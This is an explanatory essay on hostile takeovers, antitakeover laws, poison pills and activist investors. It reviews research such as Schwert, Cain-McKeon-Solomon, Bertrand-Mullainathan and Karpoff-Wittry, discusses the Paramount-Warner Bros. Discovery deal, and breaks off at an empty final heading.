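In *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, Grossman and Hart (1980) showed that bids could also be rare because the threat of a takeover isn't credible. Small shareholders free-ride by refusing to sell for less than they expect the company to be worth under the bidder.

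Suppose a company is worth 100 under its present managers and 150 under a bidder, and making the bid costs 10. Shareholders hold out for 150, so the bidder would lose 10. Grossman and Hart proposed solving this with a company charter that lets a successful bidder take some value from shareholders who didn't sell, for instance by buying the company's assets cheaply. If the bidder can take 20, holding out is worth only 130. The bidder can then buy the company for 130 and make 150 − 130 − 10 = 10.

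In general, the bidder's profit is

min(D, I) − C,

where D is the value the bidder can take from holdouts, I is the improvement in the company's value and C is the cost of the bid. If D is smaller than C, nobody bids, however badly the managers run the company.

US law gives bidders another way around free-riding. A buyer with a majority of the shares can usually force out the remaining shareholders at the bid price, so they gain nothing by waiting. Amihud, Sundaram and Kahan analyse a closely related solution. A merger that the target's board supports is simpler, because once a majority of shareholders vote for it, the rest generally have to accept the price. Even a hostile bidder therefore has good reason to seek the board's agreement.

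### How researchers decide that a bid is hostile

Many bids are hostile for only part of their history, so the number of hostile bids depends heavily on the definition. Schwert's *Hostile Takeovers?* applied four tests of hostility to 2,346 bids for companies listed on US exchanges between 1975 and 1996.

| Test | Hostile bids | % of bids tested |
|---|---|---|
| The *Wall Street Journal* or the Dow Jones news service called the bid hostile | 174 | 7.4 |
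| A commercial database recorded an unsolicited offer that managers resisted (1,389 bids since 1980) | 300 | 21.6 |
| The bidder named a price without negotiating first | 990 | 42.2 |
| Takeover rumours, or a buyer's disclosure that it might seek control, came before the bid | 1,043 | 44.5 |

The tests often disagreed about individual bids. The press and database labels correlated at only 0.50, and the fourth test correlated with the others at 0.15 to 0.21.

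Schwert explains going public as a negotiating tactic. If the two sides reach a deal in private, the first announcement looks friendly, however bitter the talks were. If the talks break down, the bidder may publish its offer to pressure the directors, or the target may reveal it to attract other buyers. Many of these fights still end in agreement. TheWrap's *Paramount's Warner Bros. Discovery Pursuit Follows Shaky History for Hostile Bids* gives the example of Twitter, whose board adopted a poison pill against Elon Musk in 2022 and then accepted his $44 billion offer.

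### Frequency and success

The longest series is in *Do Takeover Laws Matter?* (Cain, McKeon and Solomon, 2014), which counts completed takeovers of US companies from 1965 to 2013, excluding banks, railroads, airlines and utilities. It classifies a takeover as hostile if the offer was unsolicited and the target resisted for a time.

| Period | Hostile share of completed takeovers | Chance that a company falls to a hostile bidder in a year |
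|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 40% in 1967, 8.3% by 1969 | – |
| 1970s | 28.9% at the peak | 0.52% in 1973 |
| 1980s | Another peak, then a sharp fall | 0.23% in 1987 |
| 1990s to 2013 | Below 5% on average | 0 to 0.10% since 1995 |

The sample averages about 4,060 companies a year. At that size, 0.52 percent is about 21 companies and 0.10 percent is four.

By this measure, hostile takeovers were most common in the early 1970s, with a second, lower peak in the 1980s. The 1980s are probably known for hostile takeovers partly because the targets were large and included many Fortune 500 companies. The comparison between decades is rough, because the figures before 1975 come from newspaper searches and the later ones from existing datasets. In Schwert's data, which include failed bids, hostility was most common in 1982–89 and 1995–96 under the database test. All four tests show a significant move away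 from hostility after 1991.

Hostile bids were still rare two decades later. Snow Jensen's *Are hostile takeovers of business organizations a threat anymore* (2013), a law firm's summary of a newspaper column, reports 12 attempts in 2012 and three by August 2013. Cain and colleagues, however, describe a surge in 2013, with hostile deals reaching about 5 percent of completed takeovers, though a few deals can look like a trend when the numbers are this small.

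Most hostile bids fail. TheWrap puts their success rate at 20 to 40 percent over the past two decades. Schwert found that a takeover was 33.8 percent less likely to succeed if the bidder hadn't negotiated first, even though a sale to a different bidder counted as a success. The success rate of hostile bidders understates the danger to managers, because managers who defeat one bidder can still lose the company to another.

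### Takeover laws and hostile bids

*Do takeover laws matter?* (Cain, McKeon and Solomon, 2017), the published version of the same research, examined 17 takeover laws between 1965 and 2014. Legislatures and courts made these laws largely without regard to how any one company was doing, so the laws are better evidence than the defences companies choose for themselves.

Laws that approved poison pills had no discernible effect on hostile activity. Business combination laws, which make a hostile buyer wait years before merging with its target, had none either. Fair price laws did reduce hostile takeovers. These laws generally require a bidder to pay the last shareholders as much as the first, unless the board consents. Without them, a bidder can offer a high price for a majority of the shares and a lower one for the rest, which pushes shareholders to sell early. Fair price laws may therefore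 deter bids by making it safe for shareholders to hold out, the problem Grossman and Hart described.

Cain and colleagues also combined the laws into an index of how well each company was protected. Better-protected companies were worth less, as one would expect if protected managers did a worse job. But when these companies received a bid, their shareholders got higher premiums, probably because their boards could bargain harder. In the 2014 version, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

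The results for three kinds of law also changed in the 2014 version, so none of them is very secure. In that version, hostile takeovers fell significantly after business combination laws and rose after states approved poison pills, perhaps because bidders could tell from clearer rules which obstacles they had to overcome. An initial test found no significant effect from fair price laws.

One likely reason is that completed hostile takeovers are so rare that the whole sample probably contains only a few hundred. Another is that business combination laws spread quickly. Weighted by company size, the share of companies they covered rose from zero in 1984 to over 95 percent by 1990, which left few unprotected companies for comparison.

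Companies that were more exposed to hostile takeovers were worth less between 1965 and 1979, but worth more from the 1980s on. Cain and colleagues point out that bidders in the earlier period often used coercive offers, which the first takeover laws were meant to stop.

### Were the targets badly run?

If hostile takeovers discipline managers, the targets should be companies with poor results, and their managers should lose their jobs afterwards. Schwert cites several studies that confirm the second prediction, finding that management turnover rises after a hostile takeover. But a merged company usually needs only one CEO, so some of those managers would have lost their jobs even if they had done well.

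The evidence that hostile targets had performed poorly is weak. Their sales had grown 2 to 4 percentage points more slowly than the 7.8 percent average for all targets. Their return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital) was lower in some of Schwert's tests but not in others. The size of the target and the date of the bid explained more than any measure of performance.

Schwert compared hostile targets with friendly ones, which would hide the pattern if both groups were badly run. Studies that compare targets with other companies also give Manne's theory little support. The largest one Schwert reviews covered 21,887 company-years and found that size was the only reliable predictor of a takeover. Another compared 193 hostile targets from the 1980s with 194 other companies and found that earnings growth made no difference. The best support for Manne comes from a study of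 Fortune 500 companies in the early 1980s, in which a low share price relative to book value attracted hostile bids but not friendly ones.

Schwert concludes that most hostility is bargaining. Bids that the database labelled hostile were 15.5 percent more likely to start an auction, and their premiums were about 15 percentage points higher. A CEO who only wanted to stay independent would have no reason to invite a second bidder, though one who expected to lose might look for a friendlier buyer. *Do More Extreme Actions By Incumbent CEOs To Resist Hostile Takeover Bids* (Carline, Linn and Yadav) examines the most extreme resistance, in which companies responded to a bid with transactions that made them less valuable and harder to buy. These transactions seem to have had more to do with keeping the CEO in place, and less to do with getting a better price, than other forms of resistance did.

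*Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a review of the research on mergers, concludes that the market for corporate control produces no meaningful benefits. That may be true of the average completed bid, but it is too strong if it also covers the threat of a bid. Companies that are well protected against takeovers are worth less, which suggests that shareholders gain something from the threat.

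### Why hostile bids became rare

Schwert suspects that poison pills, state laws and changes in the supply of takeover finance caused the fall after 1991. Cain and colleagues found that hostile takeovers became less common when borrowing was expensive. Finance can explain why hostile bids come in waves, but they haven't returned to their earlier levels despite long periods of cheap credit since then. The evidence on takeover laws is mixed, and we can learn little from it about the effect of pills, because most boards can adopt a pill whether or not their state has passed a law about pills.

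The overall rate of takeovers rose over time while the hostile share shrank, according to the 2014 version of Cain and colleagues' research. This suggests that many buyers who would once have gone straight to the shareholders now reach an agreement with the board. Companies have also become more willing to sell. *Taking Advantage of the Kinder Gentler Takeover*, in strategy+business, reports that the company being sold started about 45 percent of more than 3,800 deals between 1996 and 2009.

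Paying managers in shares may plausibly explain this. A CEO with many stock options, and perhaps a golden parachute (a large payment triggered by a sale), can make more from a takeover than from staying in the job. If that is the main cause, hostile bids could become much rarer without owners losing any control, because the companies still change hands.

Activist campaigns may have replaced some hostile bids. *Hedge Fund Activism vs. Hostile Takeover Bids* (Burkart and Lee, 2015) argues that activists can also broker takeovers, which would turn some potential hostile bids into agreed sales. But hedge fund activism became common only in the 2000s, about a decade after hostile takeovers collapsed, so it can't have caused the collapse.

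Managers might also have improved, leaving bidders with less to fix. This would fit Kaplan and Minton's suggestion that boards took over the hostile bidders' job in the 1990s. But Cain and colleagues found that exposure to takeovers still affected companies' value in the 1990s and 2000s, which suggests that takeovers still had problems to correct. Share-based pay and private negotiation probably account for much of the decline, and takeover defences let boards insist on negotiating.

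### Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery

In early December 2025, Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of HBO and CNN, agreed to sell its studio and streaming businesses to Netflix. Paramount, which had already made six offers for Warner, then made a hostile bid, offering shareholders $30 a share for the whole company. Warner had no poison pill.

Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant*, describes what followed. Warner's leaders repeatedly backed Netflix. Paramount prepared to seek shareholders' votes directly, and its preliminary *Proxy Statement* (Paramount Skydance, 2026) is dated January 22. Paramount raised its offer to $31 in February, Netflix withdrew, and Warner's board signed a merger agreement with Paramount. Both boards approved the deal unanimously, according to World Screen's *WBD Sets Shareholder Meeting Date to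 Approve Paramount Transaction*. The bid was hostile by all four of Schwert's tests, but someone who looked only at the final agreement would count it as friendly.

Shareholders overwhelmingly approved the merger on April 23, 2026. In a separate advisory vote, they rejected the payments Warner's executives would receive from it, by more than 1.4 billion votes to 307.7 million, as Axios' *Warner Bros. Discovery shareholders approve Paramount Skydance deal* (2026) reports. The Justice Department said in June that it wouldn't intervene, and Paramount settled in September with states that had sued to stop the deal. The takeover closed on October 6 for $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion including debt, and the combined company is now called Skydance.

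Some of this fits Manne's theory. Warner's shares had traded at $12.54, about 40 percent of the final price, before the takeover interest became known. Its CEO, David Zaslav, had spent four years cutting jobs and shelving finished films, and left when the deal closed.

But a high premium doesn't prove that the old managers were bad, because a buyer may also pay it for assets that are worth more combined with its own. Two large entertainment companies wanted Warner's studio and streaming service. Months before the hostile bid, Warner had announced that it was open to a sale, so its board was resisting a particular buyer rather than the loss of its independence. Politics may also have affected the result. John Coffee, a corporate governance expert at Columbia University, told TheWrap in December that Paramount had powerful allies, including in the White House, and that the usual statistics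 on hostile bids might not apply.

Zaslav's exit is also hard to see as a punishment. Lang (2026) reports in *David Zaslav Walks With $606 Million As WB Workers Face More Cuts* that he received $606.1 million in stock-related compensation, including about $381.7 million from options. The case therefore looks mainly like competition for assets, although poor management may have helped make them cheap.

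Warner's shareholders had a binding vote on the sale and approved it at a price far above what their shares had been worth. They also voted against the executives' payments, but that vote was only advisory, and the board went ahead with the payments.

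## Natural experiments: antitakeover laws and poison pills

Counting hostile bids can't show how the threat of a bid affects managers who never receive one. State legislatures unintentionally gave economists a way to study this in the 1980s, when they passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Each law applied only to companies incorporated in the state that passed it. If a law weakened the takeover threat for those companies alone, any change in their behaviour relative to other companies would measure the effect the threat had been having. Economists call this a natural experiment because lawmakers, not researchers, decided which companies were affected.

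Researchers usually make the comparison with difference-in-differences. *Enjoying the Quiet Life* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) explains the method with Pennsylvania, which passed an antitakeover law in 1989, and New Jersey, which didn't pass one that year. The hourly wages in this table are invented.

| Companies incorporated in | Before 1989 | After 1989 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | $10.00 | $10.60 | $0.60 |
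| New Jersey | $9.00 | $9.40 | $0.40 |

Wages at the Pennsylvania companies rose by 60 cents, but some of that might have happened anyway. The New Jersey companies, which had no new law, show how much. The estimated effect of the law is

(10.60 − 10.00) − (9.40 − 9.00) = 0.20,

or 20 cents an hour. It doesn't matter that Pennsylvania's wages were higher to begin with. The method does assume that without the law, wages would have risen by the same amount in both groups. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers check whether the two groups were moving in parallel before the law.

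### The laws

Most studies use one or more of three kinds of law. *Corporate Takeover Defenses* (Karpoff and Wittry, 2022) counts how many states have each.

- Business combination laws (33 states) make a hostile buyer wait, usually for three to five years, before merging with the company or selling its assets.
- Control share acquisition laws (29 states) take away the votes attached to a large new stake unless the other shareholders vote to restore them.
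- Fair price laws (27 states) set a minimum price for buying out the remaining shareholders.

Business combination laws looked like the most serious obstacle to takeovers in the 1980s because many bidders borrowed heavily and planned to repay the loans by selling parts of the target.

### Bertrand and Mullainathan's "quiet life"

Bertrand and Mullainathan studied the business combination laws that 30 states passed between 1985 and 1991. They matched company accounts to confidential census data on individual factories, which gave them about 224,000 yearly observations from 1976 to 1995.

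The plant data let them separate the effect of a law from the state of the local economy. A company can operate outside the state where it is incorporated, and about three-quarters of the companies had plants in other states. Suppose two factories are both in New York, but one belongs to a company incorporated in Delaware and the other to one incorporated in California. The factories face the same local economy, but only the Delaware company gained protection when Delaware passed its law in 1988.

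After a law passed, protected companies paid production workers about 1 percent more and white-collar workers about 4 percent more. The yearly chance that a company would close or sell a plant fell by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of about 9 percent. The chance that a plant was new to the company, whether built or bought, fell by 1.9 points, from an average of about 6.5 percent. The two declines roughly cancelled out, so companies didn't grow.

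Plants also became less efficient. Their productivity ranking within their industry fell by just over one percentile, and their return on capital fell by 0.8 percentage points, from an average of 21 percent.

Bertrand and Mullainathan found little sign that managers who no longer feared a takeover built empires by expanding their companies, as many economists had expected. The exception was a rise of roughly 10 percent in head-office and other support staff. They concluded that the typical manager wanted a quiet life. The threat of a takeover had apparently been pushing managers to close plants and open new ones. Closing a plant means layoffs and perhaps a fight with a union, and opening one means finding a good project and learning a new business.

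Protected companies built, bought, closed and sold fewer plants. This fits a weaker takeover threat better than a simple drop in actual takeovers, though such a drop could also explain the results, since buyers often close or sell plants.

The timing also supports the conclusion. Wages, plant closures and productivity hardly differed between the groups in the year before a law, and the effects were largest two or more years afterwards. The wage evidence is weaker. The increase for production workers was no longer statistically significant when the comparison included only states that eventually passed a law. The white-collar figures come from just four census years and don't account for local conditions.

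In *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (2010), Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller asked whether competition could discipline managers as the takeover threat does. They found that after states passed business combination laws, operating performance fell in industries with little competition but did not fall significantly in competitive ones. A manager who could lose customers to rivals has a reason to keep costs down even if nobody can buy the company. If that is right, a weak takeover threat doesn't necessarily leave managers free to do as they like.

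Dozens of studies used the same laws to examine innovation, debt, executive pay and other topics. They all assumed the laws made hostile takeovers noticeably less likely, but Cain and colleagues found no effect of business combination laws on the number of hostile takeovers. Lawyers doubted the assumption because they thought companies already had a much stronger defence, the poison pill.

### How a poison pill works

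A poison pill, officially a shareholder rights plan, dilutes a hostile buyer's stake by letting all the other shareholders buy new shares at a discount. It is typically triggered when the buyer's stake reaches 10 to 20 percent of the company.

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares worth $10 each, and a bidder buys 200 of them. The pill lets the other shareholders buy one new share for $5 for each of their 800 existing shares. If they all do, the company receives $4,000 in cash and has 1,800 shares. Each share is then worth

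(10,000 + 4,000) / 1,800 = $7.78.

The bidder's stake shrinks from 20 percent of the company to 11 percent, and its value falls from $2,000 to $1,556. The lost $444 goes to the other shareholders, who paid $4,000 for new shares and now own stock worth $12,444. The board sets the terms, so it can make the penalty much larger. If the other shareholders could buy four new shares at $1 each for every share they held, the bidder would own less than 5 percent of the company and lose more than two-thirds of its investment.

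The pill also gives the other shareholders a reason not to sell to the bidder, because those who keep their shares can use the rights. Catan and Kahan (2014) write in *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes* that nobody had ever acquired a company while a pill of this kind was in force, and that only one buyer had ever triggered one, in a business dispute rather than a takeover.

Early pills were weaker because they let shareholders buy the acquirer's stock at half price only if the acquirer merged with the company. In 1985 the financier James Goldsmith got around such a pill at the paper company Crown Zellerbach by buying a majority of the shares without carrying out a merger.

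A board can cancel its pill for a trivial sum before a bidder crosses the threshold. The bidder's best response is therefore to stay just below the threshold, run a proxy contest, and have the new directors cancel the pill. This takes at most about a year if all the directors stand for election every year. If the board is staggered, so that only about a third of the directors stand each year, the company can usually hold out until the second annual meeting. The bidder has to keep its offer and financing in place throughout, while the company's value and the credit markets may change. The staggered board gives the pill much of its strength because it delays the one reliable way of removing it.

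### Did the laws add anything?

Catan and Kahan argue that a valid pill made all three kinds of antitakeover law nearly irrelevant. The laws restrict what a hostile buyer can do after acquiring a large stake, but a pill stops the buyer from acquiring that stake. Winning a proxy contest overcomes both, because the new board can cancel the pill and approve the bid under the laws.

Delaware's Supreme Court upheld a poison pill in November 1985, a little over two years before the state passed its business combination law. About half of all listed companies are incorporated in Delaware. Most studies treat 1988, when the law passed, as the year these companies gained protection, but they could already use the pill, which is a stronger defence.

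Martin Lipton, a leading takeover defence lawyer, seems to have held the same view. When two Delaware rulings restricted the use of pills in 1988, his firm sent clients a memo warning that they might have to reincorporate in another state. In the memo, the firm took no account of the business combination law that Delaware had passed a few months earlier.

Some companies couldn't rely on a pill because courts applying the law of six other states had held or strongly suggested that modern pills were invalid. The legislatures later overruled those courts. Catan and Kahan found seven hostile bids in which the board couldn't use a pill but did have the protection of an antitakeover law, and the law didn't stop any of them.

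Catan and Kahan then checked how Bertrand and Mullainathan's method would have classified 2,391 companies. It gave the wrong date of protection for 10.5 percent of them, because of errors about when states passed their laws, which companies the laws covered and where companies were incorporated. When Catan and Kahan also took poison pills into account, the share rose to 66 percent. The method was wrong about 63 percent of the pairs in which it treated one company as newly protected and the other as a comparison.

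These classification errors don't by themselves prove that the quiet-life results are false. Random errors would normally make a real effect harder to find. But Catan and Kahan point out that these errors affect whole states at once, so they could also create an effect where none exists.

Catan and Kahan didn't rerun the plant study, but they repeated three others and found that the reported effect disappeared in each. One had concluded that directors and executives reduced their shareholdings once a law protected them. Insider shareholdings were already lower in the states that later passed laws, but the study's main analysis didn't account for this. When Catan and Kahan corrected for it, the estimated effect changed from negative to slightly positive and was statistically insignificant. In a comparison of the same companies before and after the laws, average insider ownership fell by about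 a hundredth of a percentage point.

### What else was changing

In *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, Karpoff and Wittry (2015) agree that many of the studies went wrong but think researchers can repair them. They identify several factors that distort the comparison.

The first is a set of older laws, in force in 38 states by 1982, that let regulators review and delay takeover bids, in some cases even for companies incorporated elsewhere. The US Supreme Court effectively struck these laws down in June 1982. Of the companies that later came under a business combination law, 90 percent had been under one of the older laws. A study that starts in 1976 therefore treats several years of very strong protection as years with none. Massachusetts companies, for example, had strong protection from 1976 to 1982, then little until a control share law in 1987,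 which was followed by a business combination law in 1989.

Court rulings also changed how much protection the antitakeover laws gave managers. Several courts had held the new laws unconstitutional before the Supreme Court upheld Indiana's control share law in 1987. An appeals court upheld a business combination law in 1989. Until then, neither managers nor bidders could be sure how strong the protection was.

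Karpoff and Wittry list 49 antitakeover laws in 23 states that at least 46 companies had promoted. On July 28, 1987, Mesa Petroleum announced plans to buy $15 million of Boeing's stock. Within two weeks, Washington's legislature met in a special session and passed a business combination law. A company that asks for protection from a potential bidder may already have problems, so a later decline in its results may have nothing to do with the law. Other companies declined protection. About 11 percent of the 4,141 companies in a widely used database opted out of at least one law for a year or more.

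*Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (Karpoff and Wittry, 2018) tested how much this mattered by estimating the effect of business combination laws on seven company outcomes, first in the usual way and then with controls for the other laws, the court rulings and the companies that lobbied. The estimates in the table, in percentage points, come from a replication in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don’t Actually Do Much* (Baker, 2025).

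| Outcome | Usual estimate | With controls | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | −1.7 | −0.8 | No |
| Capital spending | 0.3 | 0.2 | No |
| Growth in plant and equipment | −1.6 | −0.8 | No |
| Cash holdings | −0.8 | −0.5 | No |
| Growth in total assets | −4.4 | −4.1 | Yes |
| Overhead costs | 1.8 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Debt | 2.3 | 2.0 | Yes |

Four of the seven effects lost their statistical significance. But laws that explicitly allowed poison pills were associated with a return on assets 1.1 points lower, higher overhead costs and more debt. Karpoff and Wittry conclude that some antitakeover laws affected companies, but that researchers had often been studying the wrong ones.

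Their controls may matter less than the table suggests. Baker found that the differences between the two sets of estimates were small enough to be due to chance. An effect that was only just significant can lose its significance after a small change.

Karpoff and Wittry also dispute the claim that pills make every other defence redundant. In their 2022 survey, they say that a pill's legal status isn't completely secure, and they cite evidence that directors who adopt pills suffer in their later careers. If directors are reluctant to use a pill, a law that protects the company automatically could still be worth having. Baker answers that a board relying on an antitakeover law must also refuse the bid, so investors would have just as much reason to blame the directors. That seems right for a bid that has already arrived, but a law can also discourage a bidder from making an offer, in which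 case the directors have nothing to refuse.

### Newer methods

Baker kept most of Karpoff and Wittry's design but estimated a separate effect for each year, from five years before a law to five years after. An ordinary difference-in-differences estimate gives one average effect for all the years after the law. If a law caused a change, outcomes for covered and uncovered companies should move together beforehand and diverge afterwards. For business combination laws, the outcomes often began to diverge before the law, or the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

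The other problem is that states passed their laws at different times, so a company that already has protection can serve as the comparison for one that has just gained it. New Jersey had passed its own business combination law in 1986. Suppose that 10 cents of the 40-cent rise in its wages after 1989 were a delayed effect of that law. Without any law, wages would have risen by 30 cents, so Pennsylvania's law raised them by 30 cents rather than the estimated 20. If the delayed effect were large enough, the estimate could be negative even though both laws had raised wages.

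To avoid this, Baker built a separate dataset for each year in which states adopted a law, left out companies that already had protection, and combined the results. Most of the estimates for business combination laws were then close to zero. This kind of bias tends to hide effects, so it can't fully explain why earlier studies found so many. The differences that began before the laws are a more likely explanation.

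The evidence that pill laws had effects was a little stronger at first, with signs of more debt and higher overhead costs. But when Baker then applied another recent method, which compares companies using only their characteristics before the law, none of the average effects was statistically significant. The strongest was a rise in debt of about 2 percent of assets, with a margin of error from roughly −1 to 5 percent. Most theories predict less debt, because managers who feel safe should want to avoid the payments it forces them to make.

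The title of Baker's April 2025 draft claims more than these results support. In each version of the new estimates, the range for return on assets includes both zero and the 1.1-point fall that Karpoff and Wittry reported for pill laws, which would be large enough to matter to shareholders. The newer version of the paper, *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions* (Baker, 2025), has a more cautious title and finds "scant evidence" of a consistent effect.

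Baker also didn't re-examine wages or plant openings and closings, so Bertrand and Mullainathan's results on those remain unrefuted. But these results depend on the same laws and much the same method, so they are weak evidence that the threat of a takeover keeps managers working hard.

The critiques don't show that the threat of takeover is unimportant, either. If business combination laws barely changed that threat, companies had no reason to behave differently after the laws passed, and we learn little from the experiment about what managers would do if the threat disappeared.

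### Pills that nobody has adopted

Comparing companies that have a poison pill with companies that don't is a poor way to measure the pill's effect, because a board can adopt one in a day without asking shareholders, using documents that lawyers have prepared in advance. A company without a pill is therefore almost as well protected as a company with one, but a researcher who records which companies have pills will class it as unprotected. Legal scholars call the unused option to adopt a pill a shadow pill, and a bidder has to plan for it from the start.

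A board that expects a bid is also more likely to adopt a pill, so companies with pills may receive more bids even if pills discourage bidders. The same problem affects research on other defences. Early studies found no link between the number of defences a company had and its chance of being taken over. According to Karpoff and Wittry's survey, a 2017 study that accounted for companies adding defences when they thought they might be taken over found that companies with more defences were less likely to be acquired.

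Evidence on pills that boards adopted in ordinary times is mixed. Cremers, Guernsey and colleagues, in *Shadow Pills, Actual Pill Policy, and Firm Value*, cite studies that link pills to higher share returns, higher takeover premiums and better operating performance, and others that found no deterrent effect on takeovers. The later *Shadow Pills, Visible Pill Policy, and Firm Value* (2026) notes that pills could be associated with low company value because troubled companies adopt them. It therefore studies state laws that made pills legally safer, since these laws strengthened both existing pills and those that companies could still adopt.

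Investors seem to have cared about the right to adopt a pill. Karpoff and Wittry report that share prices fell by an average of 1.1 percent on news of laws allowing pills, compared with about 0.5 percent for business combination laws. Ohio's pill law was associated with a fall of 1.9 percent. In the same research, antitakeover laws had a clear effect on share prices only at companies without defences of their own. Since the pill laws didn't give any company a pill, investors were apparently reacting to what boards could now do if a bidder appeared.

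The pandemic showed how quickly boards could use this power. When share prices collapsed in the spring of 2020, dozens of American companies adopted poison pills within weeks because the low prices had made the companies cheap to buy. A survey that January would have found no pill at most of them, although their boards could already have adopted one.

One of these companies was Williams Companies, a natural gas pipeline operator in Oklahoma. Its board adopted a one-year pill in March 2020, mainly because it was worried about activists, although it knew of no specific activist or bidder threatening the company. The pill took effect at only 5 percent ownership, well below the usual threshold, and it treated investors as a single group if they acted in parallel towards a shared goal. Shareholders had to worry that merely discussing the company with each other could trigger it.

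In February 2021, Delaware's Court of Chancery struck the pill down. It held that a general fear of activism didn't justify interfering with shareholders' rights. The board also said it wanted to detect activists who were quietly building large stakes. The court was willing to assume this aim could be legitimate, but found that the pill went much too far. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision that November.

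Nobody had triggered the pill, so any harm it did came from deterring investors from starting conversations and campaigns. A defence can affect shareholders even if nobody uses it, and a shadow pill can do so before a board adopts it. The ruling left boards free to use ordinary pills against hostile bidders, but it made extreme pills against activists much harder to defend. It therefore also strengthened activists' position at other Delaware companies, including those that had never had a pill.

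## Campaign data: what activist investors obtain

Activist campaigns are still common, although hostile bids have become rare. As Brav, Jiang and Li (2022) note in *Governance by Persuasion*, an activist holds only a minority stake. It can't outvote the other shareholders, so it has to persuade the board or win enough shareholder votes to replace some directors.

### From the first purchase to the vote

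An activist starts by buying shares quietly, because the price usually rises once other investors find out. When its stake passes 5 percent, it has to file a Schedule 13D with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Since 2024 the deadline has been five business days, down from ten calendar days.

At the largest companies, activists may never hold 5 percent of the shares. *Leader-Follower Dynamics in Shareholder Activism* (2026) gives the example of Salesforce, a software company worth around $130 billion when five activists targeted it in 2022. A 5 percent stake would have cost $6.5 billion, and none of them held that much. A researcher who collects campaigns from 13D filings would miss the Salesforce case.

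The activist then presents its demands, usually in private at first. If the board refuses, the activist asks for board seats and threatens to nominate its own candidates. Companies accept nominations only during a set window before the annual meeting. According to Barclays' *2024 Review of Shareholder Activism* (2025), 77 percent of these windows in the United States open between December and February, so activists launch many of their campaigns in the autumn. If the two sides still can't agree, shareholders vote.

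Most activist campaigns stop before the final stage, partly because of the cost. Gantchev's *The Costs of Shareholder Activism* divides the average cost of a full campaign, $10.71 million, into three stages.

| Stage | Average cost, $ million |
|---|---|
| Negotiating over demands | 2.94 |
| Seeking board seats | 1.83 |
| Proxy contest | 5.94 |

Gantchev inferred these costs from activists' decisions rather than from their bills. If activists often give up before a proxy contest even when winning would be valuable, the contest is probably expensive.

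Suppose an activist owns $100 million of a company's shares, expects success to raise their value by 15 percent, and has a 50 percent chance of winning a proxy contest. The contest is worth $7.5 million on average and costs $5.94 million. The activist has already spent $4.77 million by this stage, so the campaign as a whole loses money on average, but the activist should still fight the contest because it can't recover the earlier spending by stopping.

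With a $75 million stake, the contest would be worth only $5.6 million, and the activist should give up. A board that knows this can safely refuse the earlier demands too, so small changes in the cost of the last stage can affect campaigns that never reach it.

*Leader-Follower Dynamics* gives a newer cost estimate of $2.43 million per intervention, which it attributes to Albuquerque, Fos and Schroth (2022). This is probably so much lower than Gantchev's total mainly because most campaigns end early, while his total is for those that reach the final stage.

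Activists also need support from other shareholders, and regulators have made some of those shareholders more cautious. Alsheimer, Harris and colleagues report in *2025 Shareholder Activism Trends and What to Expect in 2026* that many institutions became more passive toward companies after the SEC issued new guidance in 2025 on who must file a 13D. Hedgeweek's *SEC warns asset managers over activist campaign coordination* reports that in October 2026 the SEC told asset managers it could treat them more strictly if they coordinated to influence companies.

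### The universal proxy card

Until 2022, each side in a proxy contest sent shareholders its own voting card, listing only its own candidates. A shareholder who voted by proxy had to choose one card, so someone who wanted to keep six of the company's directors and add two of the activist's generally had to vote at the meeting.

For meetings after August 31, 2022, the SEC has required each side's proxy card to list all the candidates, so shareholders can vote for a mix from both sides. FCLTGlobal's *What a record year of shareholder activism reveals about the companies* says this has made campaigns much cheaper, because the company's ballot now includes the activist's nominees. The activist still has some costs, because it must file a proxy statement and solicit holders of at least 67 percent of the votes.

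Activists won six of the 38 board seats they sought in US proxy fights in 2024, down from 15 seats won in 2023, according to Barclays. Many people had expected the new universal proxy card to help activists win, and 2024 was the first full year after its first proxy season. *The Recent Evolution of Shareholder Activism in the United States* (Tonello, Marchis-Mouren and Jones) counts 57 proxy contests at Russell 3000 companies in the first ten months of 2025, of which eight went to a vote. The companies won five, and the activists won some of the seats they wanted in the other three. At the oil refiner Phillips 66, for example, Elliott Investment Management won two of the four seats it sought.

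These votes can't show whether the card strengthened activists. If it makes an activist more likely to win, a sensible board will concede sooner, and the contests that still go to a vote will be the ones the board expects to win. Activists could then lose more votes while getting more of what they want. Alsheimer and colleagues think the card favours settlements and makes a complete victory less likely for either side, which fits the partial wins of 2025.

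### Returns, dismissals and directors' careers

*Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Brav, Jiang and colleagues, 2008), the best-known study of these campaigns, covers about 1,000 of them in the US between 2001 and 2006. The funds seldom sought control and were usually not confrontational, and they succeeded at least partly in two-thirds of cases.

Around the announcement, the target's shares rose about 7 percentage points more than general market movements would explain, a difference called the abnormal return. The gain didn't reverse over the following year. Targets also paid out more cash to shareholders, and their operating performance improved.

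CEO turnover rose by almost 10 percentage points in the year after the announcement, relative to companies of similar size and valuation in the same industry. Thomas Keusch's *Shareholder Activists and Frictions in the CEO Labor Market* (2023) also found that boards were more likely to dismiss their CEOs during activist campaigns. Keusch's explanation is that activists help overcome the board's own reluctance to act, which Taylor and Lyman tried to measure in dollars.

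Directors have personal reasons to give in to activists. In *Shareholder Democracy in Play* (2014), Vyacheslav Fos and Margarita Tsoutsoura examined all US proxy contests from 1996 to 2010 and found that, after a contest, directors lost seats at the targeted company and at companies that no activist had targeted.

Directors of a failing company might have lost directorships even without a contest, so Fos and Tsoutsoura compared directors on staggered boards who were up for election in the year of the contest with colleagues on the same board who weren't. They estimated that facing a direct threat of removal cost the median director $1.3 million to $2.9 million in lost income until retirement. That is a large loss for someone in a part-time job, and it gives directors a reason to replace a CEO before an activist tries to remove them.

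### Companies that change before anyone targets them

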